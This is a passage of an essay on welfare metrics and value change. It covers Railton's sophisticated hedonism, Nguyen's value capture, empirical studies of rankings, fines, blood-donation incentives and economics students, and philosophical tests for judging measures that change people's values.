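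Railton's solution starts with a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells him to think less about the result and more about the game. He does, and he comes to love tennis for its own sake and wins more often. He would have abandoned this approach if his game had got worse, but he doesn't think about that while he plays.

A "sophisticated hedonist" treats life the same way. He wants the happiest life he can have, but he notices that the happiest people tend to be loyal friends who don't calculate, so he tries to become one. Merely seeming loyal wouldn't help, because that isn't what makes those people happy. If he succeeds, he acts for his friends' sake, though he still wouldn't live this way if it were incompatible with a happy life.

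If Clara is a sophisticated hedonist, she may have loved Daniel for himself even though she believes happiness is the only good. When he dies she will grieve, and an offer of equal happiness won't console her right away. Her love probably wouldn't have made her so happy if she could have transferred it to the orchestra.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that the problem with such a friendship is the conditions that govern it, so changing the person's motives doesn't help. Anne might be no happier to learn that John never calculates but would leave her if the marriage stopped serving his goal. Railton replies that almost all commitments have conditions, and that "contingency is not expendability." People drift apart when one of them moves away, and we don't conclude that they were never friends. A man can also be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although he can't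 always put both of them first.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that real love must be unconditional, but Anne might care what the condition is. Ending a marriage because two people have made each other miserable is different from ending it because one of them could be slightly happier elsewhere. Railton says that a sensible hedonist wouldn't leave for the second reason, since people who are always reconsidering their commitments miss the deeper satisfactions. He leaves open whether a commitment that depends on one's own happiness can be part of the happiest sort of life. He thinks the happiest people may be those who would reject even sophisticated hedonism. If so, a hedonist would have a reason to stop believing in hedonism.

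*The Alienation Objection* describes a different reply, which it calls subsumption. On this view, direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian motive, so utilitarians don't need to hide their standard from themselves. Someone who wants everyone to live well already wants Daniel to live well, for his own sake. This explains how Clara could care about Daniel directly, but not why she should care about him more than about the stranger.

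Nussbaum's prediction is about people who live by the belief that all goods are commensurable. Railton's sophisticated hedonist keeps his love for his friends by not living by that belief from day to day, so his example partly supports her. It also shows that a society could accept a single standard of value without losing love and grief, as long as its members didn't apply it to each other in everyday life.

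Railton treats happiness as one of several goods; others include knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. Each good would have a weight, and the right act would be the one that contributes most to the weighted total in the long run. He suspects that the idea of a single goal behind everything we care about is itself a sign of being cut off from those things.

### Does a common unit make people replaceable?

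The weights in Railton's list let us add different goods in a common unit, but they don't make the goods the same. Suppose Clara's marriage contributed 500 units of solidarity and 300 of happiness, while the orchestra would contribute 500 units of purposeful activity and 300 of happiness. The total is 800 either way. But Clara can still identify solidarity as what the orchestra wouldn't give her, and believing in the weights gives her no reason to stop missing it.

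The third step of Nussbaum's argument therefore requires that goods differ in nothing that matters except amount, which is a stronger assumption than that they share a common unit. Pasnau thought Socrates needed the same assumption.

Believing in many kinds of good doesn't make people irreplaceable either. The classicist Gregory Vlastos, whom Nussbaum quotes, complained that Plato's lover loves people only for their good qualities and so never loves a whole person. The complaint applies equally to a lover with a longer list of qualities. Suppose Clara valued Daniel only for his wit, his patience and his knowledge of birds, and regarded these as three different kinds of good. If she met another man with all three in the same degree, she would have nothing to miss about Daniel.

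Nussbaum wonders what makes a person unique. It might be a new combination of qualities that other people could also have, or something more elusive. In the *Symposium*, the politician Alcibiades gives a drunken speech about loving Socrates. He says that other people might share Socrates' virtues, but that nobody, past or present, is like him. For Clara, part of the answer is surely shared history. The new man may know as much about birds as Daniel did, but he wasn't there when she and Daniel got lost looking for an owl.

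The Aristotelian alternative needs Aristotle's emphasis on particular people and situations to explain why a new friend doesn't replace an old one. His claim that nothing makes up for a lack of friendship isn't enough, because it is about friendship in general, and a new friend would end that lack.

Nussbaum cites a remark by the Stoic philosopher Epictetus that if Menelaus had been able to think of Helen as just another woman, there would have been no *Iliad* and no *Odyssey*. The belief that one wife is as good as another would have kept Menelaus at home, and he could have held it while believing that marriage, honour and wealth have nothing in common.

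### Would fewer griefs be a loss?

Diotima's pupil can't suffer from jealousy or rejection as other lovers do, and he has little reason to harm anyone for the sake of a particular person. Many people would have survived if Menelaus had stayed at home, and Alcibiades, who loved particular people passionately, betrayed two cities. Railton also warns against romanticizing strong feelings, which can make a husband overprotective or lead a parent to favour one child. In such cases, a little distance may be part of real affection.

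These are good reasons to want less violent and less possessive love, but they may not be reasons to want people who find no one irreplaceable. Nussbaum suspects that a person who saw the landscape of value as flat would have little reason to go to one place rather than another, and so would naturally choose a life of contemplation. That life might suit a philosopher, but not someone who wanted the energy to raise a family or defend a city.

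In another speech in the *Symposium*, the comic poet Aristophanes says that human beings were once complete, until the gods cut them in half, and that love is the search for the missing half. If the god Hephaestus offered to weld two lovers together for ever, they would think this was exactly what they wanted. But Nussbaum points out that the welded pair would have no reason to move and no desire left, even for each other. People who wish never to be hurt by love again may not have considered what else they would lose.

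Those who are loved would also bear part of the loss. Anne has something to complain about even if John is perfectly content. Daniel, while he was alive, might have been sorry to learn that a good orchestra would be enough to console Clara after his death.

Imagine a father whose daughter has died. He would be glad of a drug that dulled the pain enough for him to sleep. He would probably refuse a second drug that ended his grief by convincing him that another child of equal value would leave nothing to miss, because he thinks that belief is false. A convinced monist would say the belief is true and the drug would cure him of an error. The father can't answer by pointing to how deeply he grieves, since people also feel deeply about things they have got wrong. He can say that he knew his daughter, and that when he tries to describe what he has lost, no amount of anything else fits the description.

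## Do metrics change what people value, or only what they do?

Nussbaum's prediction is hard to test directly, because few people live by the belief that all goods are commensurable. Rankings, step counts, targets and fines are common, though, and social scientists have studied how people respond to them.

Suppose a town starts paying its librarian by the number of books residents borrow. She orders more thrillers and fewer local histories, and every Friday she borrows thirty books herself and returns them on Monday. Those Friday loans are gaming, which means raising a score without serving the goal behind it, while keeping the same values. She still thinks a library is there to help its readers, but she needs the money. After a few years, though, she might come to judge libraries by their loans even when nobody is paying her to. Her values, or at least the way she applies them, would then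 have changed.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, which are step-counting wristbands. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

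He calls this value capture, and says that it happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. They are in a setting, often an institution, that presents some value in an explicit form, which is usually simplified, standardised or numerical.
3. This explicit version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of their lives.

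Nguyen's definition covers people who choose to be captured, such as someone who buys a Fitbit hoping it will make her walk more, and people who had no settled values and took the metric as a shortcut. It doesn't cover people who use a metric and stay in charge of it. Someone who wants to work for immigration reform may look up law school rankings because a well-known school would give her influence, then choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better. A walker who counts steps for three months and then asks whether she feels healthier is also in charge of the metric, as long as she would stop counting if she didn't.

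Nguyen distinguishes two forms of capture. In wholesale capture, the metric replaces the value itself, and people describe what they care about differently. A person who chose a career for joy now says she does it for money. In application capture, people describe their values as before but use the metric to judge what meets them. An academic may still say he cares about truth and understanding, yet judge an article by counting its citations.

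Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish the librarian's possible states: what she does after the payment stops, what she chooses when her pay isn't affected, and what she says she cares about.

| | After the payment stops | Recommending a book to a friend in another town | What she says matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values unchanged | She orders local histories again | She picks one that suits the friend | Helping readers |
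| Application capture | She still judges each week by its loans | She picks whatever is most borrowed | Helping readers |
| Wholesale capture | She still judges each week by its loans | She picks whatever is most borrowed | Lending more books |

Each test can mislead. She might keep ordering thrillers out of habit, or because she has learned that readers love them. A choice that doesn't affect her pay may still affect her reputation. Asking her what matters can't reveal application capture, because her answer would be the same as before. The Friday loans might be more revealing. If the payment stopped and she kept borrowing thirty books to improve the figure, it would be hard to believe she was still trying to help anyone read.

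### Law schools and their rank

The magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. *Fear of Falling* (Sauder and Espeland, 2007) examines how the rankings affected the schools, drawing on 140 long interviews with administrators, teachers and staff. The two sociologists also visited seven schools, spoke briefly to 92 prospective students at an admissions fair, followed an online forum, and analysed application and enrolment figures.

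Administrators described spending more on marketing to impress the people who fill in the magazine's reputation survey. They also moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores on the law school admission test, because those scores counted in the formula. One man who received the reputation survey was shocked when his dean asked him to hand it over blank so administrators could fill it in strategically. The dean's request was plainly gaming, but the scholarships are harder to classify, since a school that wants able students might have offered some of them anyway.

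Most deans thought the rankings had little merit and said they followed them because other people did. One had believed, as a faculty member, that the school should disregard rankings completely, but after becoming dean he felt he had to think about them. His account fits someone whose incentives changed but whose opinions didn't. Another dean told new students he was proud that the school ranked in the bottom quarter, because it took chances on applicants and its graduates went into public service. He said he would be nervous if the school ever rose.

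The deans were right that applicants noticed. Sauder and Espeland compared each school with itself in different years, so that lasting differences between schools would not distort the result. Within the top 50, rising one place brought a school about 19 more applications and raised the share of accepted students who enrolled by about 0.2%. The strongest applicants' choices of where to apply also helped to predict a school's later rank. A small and perhaps meaningless fall in rank could therefore lead to a real decline, so even a dean sceptical of the rankings had a reason to prevent it.

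Prospective students at the admissions fair rated the influence of the rankings on their choices at 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for other guidebooks, 2.35 for friends and acquaintances, 2.18 for parents and 1.57 for academic advisers. The two sociologists also reanalysed 37 earlier interviews at a leading law school, in which more than 70% of students named the school's rank among their top three reasons for going there.

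Nguyen accepts that administrators may only have been responding to perverse incentives, but he regards the students as a clear case of value capture. His source is Espeland and Sauder's *Engines of Anxiety*, a later book from the same research, which draws on more than 200 in-depth interviews. According to Nguyen, the book reports that most students seemed to care about the rankings directly and took for granted that the point was to get into the "best" school, as the magazine defined it. Before the rankings, he says, choosing a school had made many students think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be.

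The 2007 report gives some reason to doubt that the rankings changed students' values. Students said that one of their main reasons for looking at the rankings was that they expected employers to do the same. This expectation was sensible, since 72.1% of the 221 law firm representatives in a survey that Sauder and Espeland cite said that the rankings had affected their view of law schools. A student who picks a highly ranked school to get a good job has the same values as before.

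Small differences in rank make a better test. Admissions staff reported that students often chose a school ranked only slightly higher, even when another suited them better. Some administrators thought students were wrong to imagine that law firms cared whether a school was 41st or 47th. If so, these students gave up something they wanted and gained nothing. Capture could explain that choice, but so could a mistaken belief that six places would affect their careers. To separate the two, a researcher could show students good evidence that employers ignored the difference and see whether the students still preferred the school in 41st place.

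The strongest signs that rankings change what people value, and not only what they do, are in how people felt. Administrators had met students who concluded from their law school's rank that they were second-tier people and would be second-tier lawyers. Staff at schools that fell in the rankings said they were devastated, though the schools themselves had changed little. Fear of losing applicants explains part of this, but not why a student who already has a place should feel like a lesser person. But people cared about status long before there were rankings. These students may have found a new and more precise way to feel inferior without changing their minds about what a legal education is for.

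Business schools are a useful comparison because five or six influential publications rank them by different formulas and often disagree. In 30 further interviews, business school administrators described many of the same pressures. But they said that small changes in rank mattered less, that schools kept more control over their reputations, and that outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of the rankings. If this is right, how far people defer to a metric may depend partly on whether there are competing metrics.

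### After the leading schools stopped cooperating

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had always ranked first, announced that it would no longer take part in the US News rankings. Harvard followed, and its dean, John Manning, said the school could not reconcile its principles with the rankings' method and incentives (Fortune, 2022). He gave the example of a measure of graduates' debt, which a school can improve by giving generous financial aid or by admitting more students who are rich enough not to borrow. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* reports that the schools also thought the rankings discouraged programmes for students who wanted public-interest careers, and that some lower-ranked schools were reluctant to leave.

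U.S. News kept ranking law schools despite the boycott, so the boycott doesn't show what happens when a metric is removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time*, more than 60 schools joined, and the magazine then changed its method so that it no longer needed their help. TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) lists their later ranks. Harvard came fifth, fourth and sixth in the next three rankings, while Yale and Stanford tied for first in all of them.

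The boycott is evidence that the rankings had not entirely captured the schools' leaders, since leaders who cared only about rank would hardly have withheld their data in protest. But famous schools had less to lose from a boycott than others did, and they objected to how the magazine measured quality as well as to its measuring quality at all.

Researchers may learn more from the new formula than from the boycott. According to Lat's *The New U.S. News Rankings*, graduates' employment now counts for 33% of the score, up from 14%, and passing the bar exam at the first attempt counts for 18%, up from 3%, with another 7% for passing it eventually. The opinions of other law schools count for 12.5%, down from 25%, and the magazine also gave less weight to incoming students' test scores and grades. Employment and bar results now make up 58% of the formula, and they put Stanford ahead of Yale in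 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026).

Schools that bought high test scores only for their rank should now spend less on them and more on helping graduates find work. A school that kept paying for the scores might have come to believe that they make a law school good. But it might always have believed this, so the comparison would have to include what each school did before 1990.

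Law school admissions officers' opinions of the rankings have changed only a little. *Most Law School Admissions Officers Continue to Question the Rankings’ Prestige* (2026), a press release from the education company Kaplan, reported that 58% of officers surveyed thought the rankings had lost some prestige in the last couple of years, compared with 62% in the previous survey and 51% in 2023. Kaplan's *Law Schools Believe the Rankings Have Lost Their Luster* (2024) reported that people preparing for law school still found the rankings useful. The rankings may therefore keep shaping what schools do even while many admissions officers think less of them.

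### Fines and late parents

Raz's account of friendship left open whether money could alter the conventions that make a relationship what it is. The best-known study of such a change is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. It covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998.

The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks. Six of the centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres about doubled over the next few weeks, while the four centres without a fine saw no such increase. The six centres abolished the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late about as often as they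 had while it was in force.

One explanation is that the fine changed how parents understood lateness. Before the fine, a late parent was imposing on a teacher's kindness and had reason to feel guilty. With the fine, she was buying extra child care at a low price. When the fine ended, she still thought of the extra care as a service, now free, so she kept using it. This fits Raz's view quite well, because the conventions between parents and teachers seem to have changed, and the change outlasted the fine.

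Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation in which nobody's values changed. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a centre would do if they were often late, and it might have asked them to take their child elsewhere. The fine showed them that the worst penalty was $3, and they still knew this after the fine ended. A parent who had always cared little about the teacher's evening would therefore behave the same way as one who had lost her sense of obligation.

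The counts of late arrivals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, though interviews with the parents might have helped. The researchers also followed the centres for only four weeks after the fines ended, so the old habits may have returned later. The study shows that removing an incentive does not necessarily restore the earlier behaviour. A shelf of thrillers a month after the payment stops would therefore be weak evidence that the librarian's values had changed.

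### Paying for blood

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would weaken the altruism that leads people to give it. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested this in 2008 by inviting 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden, to take the health examination that new donors need. They offered one group nothing, another about $7, and the third a choice between taking the money and giving it to charity.

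Among women, 52% agreed when there was no payment and only 30% when there was one. The charity option brought the figure back to 53%. There was no significant effect among men. The women's results suggest that some of them wanted to do a good deed and thought payment would spoil it. If so, they refused because they still cared about being generous, or about looking generous, and the payment changed what the act meant to them rather than what they valued.

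Larger studies of actual donations mostly find the opposite. In a 2013 review, the economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim looked at 19 rewards that blood services had offered, such as gift cards, T-shirts and paid time off, and found that donations went up with 18 of them. The economists also ran an experiment with the American Red Cross, telling randomly chosen past donors that they would receive a gift card for giving blood. More of them came when the card was worth $5, more still at $10, and most at $15. Some would otherwise have given at a nearby blood drive or a little later, so the total gain was smaller than it looked at any one site.

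Economists disagree more about how far to generalise from these field results than about the results themselves. A 2013 meta-analysis by Claudia Niza, Burcu Tung and Theresa Marteau pooled a small number of studies and found no clear effect of financial incentives on whether people gave blood. Even that result would not confirm the decline Titmuss expected.

The most relevant evidence on whether donors' values changed is what they did after the Red Cross rewards ended. If the gift cards had made generous people see donating as a sale, they should have given less once the cards stopped. The experiment found no long-term effect in either direction. Blood donors may differ from the parents in Haifa because people see a gift card as a thank-you and a fine as a price. Some donors may also have come to think of themselves differently but kept donating, which attendance records would not show. Still,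 these studies tested Titmuss's fear fairly, and on the whole the results went against it.

### Counting for its own sake

Fines and gift cards attach money to an act. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), the marketing researcher Jordan Etkin studied what happens when people only count what they do. In her six experiments, participants did something enjoyable and received no reward for doing more of it. In one, about a hundred students coloured in shapes, and some could see how many they had finished. In another, about as many spent a day noting their thoughts about walking, some with a pedometer. Others read for a few minutes, with or without a page count.

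People who saw a count generally did more and enjoyed it less. Etkin found that the number drew their attention to output and made the activity feel more like work. When they were free to stop, those who had seen the count were less inclined to continue. She controlled who saw the count, so these differences can't be due to people who were less keen on colouring choosing to keep a tally.

Etkin has shown that a metric can spoil an activity for the person doing it, a harm that the metric doesn't record. Her results don't supply the missing evidence for value capture, because they don't show that people adopt the metric as their own aim. Her participants' behaviour did change when nothing except the number was at stake, but they did more while the count was running and then lost interest, as though they had been working for somebody else. A person whom a step count had captured would want more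 steps, like the friends Nguyen's relative could not get to stop walking.

The two results might belong to different stages. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe putting on a Fitbit to become healthier or happier, then realising years later that they had forgotten that goal. An experiment that lasts a few minutes or a day could not detect this forgetting. It could also miss people who stop wearing the Fitbit after two weeks because they no longer enjoy their walks, and so would never become captured.

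### Happiness as a goal

The measure closest to Bentham's is a person's own judgment of how happy she is. In 2011, the psychologist Iris Mauss and her colleagues examined what happens to people who care a great deal about how happy they are. Their first study used questionnaires from 59 women. Among those with little stress, the women who valued happiness most reported lower well-being and more symptoms of depression than the others. This pattern did not appear among women under heavy stress.

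A correlation of this kind might only mean that unhappy people think about happiness more. In the second study, 69 female students read what looked like a newspaper article. Half read a version that praised the benefits of happiness, and the others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each student then watched either a cheerful or a sad film clip. Those who had read about happiness enjoyed the cheerful clip less than the others, apparently because they were disappointed by how they felt. The two groups reacted alike to the sad clip, when nobody had reason to expect to feel happy.

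Both studies used small samples of women, and the experiment changed their values for minutes rather than years. Later research has also narrowed the conclusion. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Felicia Zerwas, Brett Ford, Oliver John and Mauss (2024) used data from 1,815 people to separate two attitudes that the earlier questionnaire had combined. Some people aspire to happiness, meaning that being happy is very important to them, while others are concerned about it and keep judging whether they are happy enough. Aspiring to happiness was not linked to lower well-being, but concern was, both at the time and later. Diaries suggested that this was because people who were concerned about happiness tended to feel bad about their own reactions to good events.

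This counts against the idea that a science of welfare could harm people just by persuading them that happiness matters. Aspiring to happiness seems fairly harmless. The trouble comes from checking how happy one is, which measurement involves. A person who answers the British life satisfaction question once a year is unlikely to suffer from it, but an app that asked for a score every evening might train its users in the habit of checking, which is associated with feeling worse. Edgeworth's hedonimeter, which would have recorded pleasure continuously, would surely have been dangerous for a wearer who could see the readings.

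### Do economics courses make people selfish?

Economics students spend years working with the single preference ranking that Sen criticised, and in the simplest models people rank only what they get for themselves. If believing a theory of human nature can make people resemble it, economics students should be a good group to study.

Early studies found large differences between economics students and other people. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people tokens that they could keep or put into a common fund that benefited everyone. Most groups contributed around half of their tokens, while graduate students in economics contributed about a fifth. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. In this game each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other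 does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Economics students betrayed their partners in 60.4% of cases, and other students in 38.8%.

Those figures can't show that economics changed anyone, because less cooperative people may choose to study it. Frank and his colleagues tried to address this by comparing students in different years of study. Students closer to graduation were more cooperative in other subjects, but not in economics. This suggests that studying economics may affect cooperation, though the older students were not the same people as the younger ones.

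Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen doubted that a game like this revealed much about character. In 1996 they reported leaving stamped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. People returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. The number of envelopes was small, but the finding raises the possibility that economics students play to win in a game and still behave well when a stranger has lost money.

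Later researchers followed students over time. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) used records from the University of Zurich, where students decide anonymously each term whether to give small sums to two funds for students in need. Business students gave less often than most others, but they already did so before their first lecture, and the gap did not grow as they studied. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found a similar pattern among economics majors at the University of Washington, but students of other subjects became less likely to donate after taking economics classes. One interpretation is that the classes had less effect on the majors because they were less inclined to give to begin with.

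More recently, *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (Girardi et al., 2021) tested students before and after a term of intermediate microeconomics and compared them with students on a different course. The microeconomics students took several versions of the course, some more conventional than others. The study found no discernible effect on how selfishly students behaved in experiments, or on how selfish they believed other people to be.

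Most of the difference between economics students and others therefore seems to come from who enrols. Bauman and Rose's result for non-majors leaves open the possibility that studying economics changes students, though it concerns donations to particular student causes and might partly reflect a change in political opinion. The evidence also bears only indirectly on Nussbaum's prediction, because students can learn to use a utility function in an exam without believing that friendship and money are the same sort of thing.

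### Governments and the HDI

None of these cases involves a measure of national welfare. The best-known account of such a measure that might have captured people's values is in the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), which Nguyen cites. The United Nations published the Human Development Index with a long report on the many dimensions of quality of life, and said clearly that the ranking was a gross simplification. Most readers ignored the report, and governments around the world became very keen to improve their rank, although the index brought no concrete reward. Nguyen concludes that the index had captured the values of entire governments.

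This is more impressive than the law school example, where a lower rank cost money, because countries got no financial reward for ranking well. But prestige is also a reward. A minister whose country falls five places has to face journalists and the opposition, and can reasonably want to avoid that even while thinking the index is crude.

Governments wanted longer lives, better schooling and higher incomes before anyone combined them in an index, so a government that pursues all three may be following its own aims rather than the index. Capture would show up more clearly where the two conflict. In a poor country, an extra year of life raises the score only as much as a very small increase in income. If a health ministry there closed clinics to fund something that raised the score faster, and its officials thought they had improved people's lives, that would be strong evidence that the index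 had replaced their own aims. The 2010 change of formula offers a cleaner comparison, because the weights changed for reasons unrelated to any one country's needs. A government that shifted its spending to match the new weights would be following the index, but researchers would still need to find out whether its officials believed in those weights or only wanted a higher rank.

British officials' continued over-emphasis on benefit–cost ratios looks more like application capture. They would presumably say they still care about the public good, but if they use the ratio to decide which project is better, the metric supplies their criteria for what counts as the public good. However, they may rely on the ratio because a number is easier to defend to a superior than a judgment about how much people enjoy a riverside path. Watching how they argue for a project when nobody will check the figures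 could help show which explanation is right.

The evidence that welfare metrics have changed anyone's values is thin, and most of it consists of observers' impressions. There is much better evidence that metrics and incentives change behaviour. Rankings affect where people apply and where scholarships go, fines for lateness can make parents arrive later, and people walk and read more when they can see a count of their steps or pages. Incentives, information and changed meanings can explain nearly all of this without a change in values. Yet the studies that could measure change most precisely lasted only minutes or months, while the process Nguyen describes takes years and may not alter how people describe their own values. Finding no value capture after a term of economics or a day with a pedometer therefore doesn't rule it out after a career spent comparing projects in WELLBYs.

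## How could we judge a measure that changes the values it serves?

If a measure changed what someone valued, we couldn't tell whether the change was good just by asking her what she values, because her answer would depend on whether we asked before or after the change.

Nadia lives near her old friends and earns a modest income. Her regional government is considering a programme that would help people like her move to better-paid work elsewhere and send them a monthly chart of their earnings. Her life would score 8 out of 10 for friendship and 4 for income without the programme, and 4 for friendship and 8 for income with it. She now gives friendship a weight of 0.7 and income 0.3, but a few years in the programme would change these weights to 0.2 and 0.8.

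| | Life without the programme (8, 4) | Life with it (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| By her old weights | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| By her new weights | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Each set of weights gives a higher score to the life in which Nadia would hold those weights. An evaluator who scores each life by the weights she would have while living it will compare 6.8 with 7.2 and report a gain of 0.4.

This success is circular, because the programme produced the weights that make it a success. If Nadia had kept her old weights, the same move would have lowered her score by 1.6. The change in weights then adds 2 points without changing anything else in her life. If the government instead left her where she is and persuaded her to care only about friendship, her score would rise from 6.8 to 8, three times the programme's gain, although she would have no more of anything. This kind of score is highest when people care only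 about what they already have most of.

The British life satisfaction question may have the same weakness, since people answer it by the standards they hold that day. If a policy lowered those standards, satisfaction could rise and the Treasury could count the rise as a gain in WELLBYs.

### The values she started with

The evaluator could record Nadia's weights before the programme begins and keep using them. The programme couldn't then influence the standard, and the evaluator would report a loss of 1.6. But this rule would also count against much of education. A boy who would rather play football than learn to read may be glad twenty years later that his teachers didn't judge their work by his preferences at six.

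Earlier values can also result from bad circumstances. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used this fable as his model of an adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). People who can't have something may stop wanting it, without noticing that this is why.

Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned not to expect good health, not because they were healthier.

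Nadia may care little about money because well-paid work has never been open to her. If so, judging the programme by her old weights would make her past disadvantage a reason not to help her. But we can't assume that a lack of opportunity shaped her values merely because she is poor and values her friends, since many rich people value theirs just as much.

### The values she ends with

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), the test is whether people would think afterwards that the nudge had made them better off, if they had all the evidence and made no errors of reasoning. Nadia's programme does more than present a choice, but we can ask her the same question, and she will say yes.

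Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have since raised a problem for the test. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values, as becoming a parent often does. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that people's own judgment gives no single answer in such cases, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. Nadia, for example, would be content with her friends if she stayed and with her salary if she left.

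Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman to show that being glad of a choice afterwards may not be a good reason for making it. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, while a child conceived in three months would be at no extra risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that hardly justifies the decision.

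Asking people both before and after the choice would resolve the cases of Deborah and Nadia, who prefer the other option beforehand. But Pettigrew describes someone who would approve of a bad choice at both times. Before adopting a child, this person values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, they would value the two lives at 12 and 8. The person prefers parenthood both times, yet it would surely be better to stay childless, with a life valued at 120 and a slight regret.

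In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) argues that what you should do for your own good doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. This suggests comparing the value of each life to the person living it. For the adoption, that means comparing 120 with 12, which gives the right answer. But for Nadia, it brings us back to 6.8 and 7.2. Although the comparison can show that a life would disappoint the person living it, it can't show that someone has taught her not to be disappointed.

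### Counting earlier and later selves together

Pettigrew's solution, in *Choosing for changing selves*, is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves who may have different values. The self who makes the decision acts for the whole group. For each possible life, she takes the value that each self in it would place on that life, gives each self a weight and adds up the weighted values.

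She has some freedom to choose the weights. She should normally give every self some weight, and perhaps give more to a past self who made sacrifices for her or a future self whom the decision will strongly affect. She may give less to a future self whose values seem alien to her, and none to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. In Pettigrew's examples, the present self counts three times as much as the future one. The table uses the same weights for Nadia.

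| | New life, as valued before | New life, as valued after | Weighted value of new life | Value of old life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |
| Nadia | 5.2 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.8 |

The first parent should adopt even though he would now prefer not to, because his future self would value the new life so highly, but the unhappy parent should not. Nadia should turn the programme down unless she gives her later self more than 80% of the weight. Pettigrew thinks a nudge is legitimate only if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after, so nudging Nadia into the programme would fail his test.

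This is a good way to stop either set of values from settling the matter alone. But it requires us to compare the strength of different selves' values, and nothing in the example shows that a point means the same to Nadia before and after the programme. A later self can also outweigh an earlier one if it is enthusiastic enough. If Nadia's scale had no upper limit and the programme left her valuing her new life at 12 instead of 7.2, the weighted value would be 6.9 and the programme would pass. A government that wanted to pass this part of the test would therefore have a reason to make people fanatical about their new lives. Pettigrew's exception for abhorrent values would not always prevent this, since a passion for a high salary is not usually abhorrent.

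### Someone who knows both lives

Mill would ask people who have known both ways of life and can still enjoy both. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates similarly argues that the philosopher is the best judge of pleasures because he has also experienced those of profit and honour, while people devoted to profit or honour have not experienced his.

A judge of this kind could correct Nadia if she imagined that a high salary would bring freedom and it brought longer hours instead. But Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) shows why such a judge can be hard to find. Paul imagines that you could become a vampire. Your friends who have done it all say that they love it and that you can't understand until you try. They know both lives, but becoming vampires changed what they care about, so their enthusiasm may be no more independent than Nadia's.

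The government could ask people who took the better-paid jobs and later came home. They too would know both lives, but they might have returned because they missed their friends more than most people would. Those who stayed away might have cared less about friendship from the start. The result of a majority vote would depend on which group the government asked.

Philosophers sometimes instead imagine an ideal version of the person who has all the facts and makes no mistakes. We then have to decide what counts as a mistake. Pettigrew considers a man who pays £140 a month into his pension and could pay £200. The man won't pay more because he cares much less about his retired self than about his present self. Some theorists think this is irrational and others don't. Pettigrew would nearly always judge the man by the man's own view of rationality, unless that view rests on misleading evidence.

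Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises a more basic difficulty with Thaler and Sunstein's standard, which is the preferences people would have without their errors. Behavioural economics has found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options. In Nadia's case, a weight of 0.7 on friendship and a weight of 0.2 could both be free of error, so correcting her mistakes might not tell us which weight to use.

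### Goods that don't depend on what she wants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that living well means having large desires and satisfying them. Socrates asks whether a man who itches, and can scratch as much as he likes for his whole life, is living happily. Callicles is reluctant to say yes. If he is right to hesitate, some satisfied wants add little to a life, and a programme that gave people such wants and the means to satisfy them would do them little good.

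Nussbaum's list of capabilities lets us say that the widows near Calcutta had lost something important even though they didn't complain. The list includes affiliation, so if a score of 4 put Nadia below the minimum, her lack of friends would also count against the programme, even if she stopped minding it.

But if the minimum for friendship were 3, both of Nadia's lives would be above it, and we would again have to decide whose weights to use. Whoever writes the list may also have values that need correcting. A committee of people who had all moved away for work might set a low minimum for friendship and sincerely think it generous.

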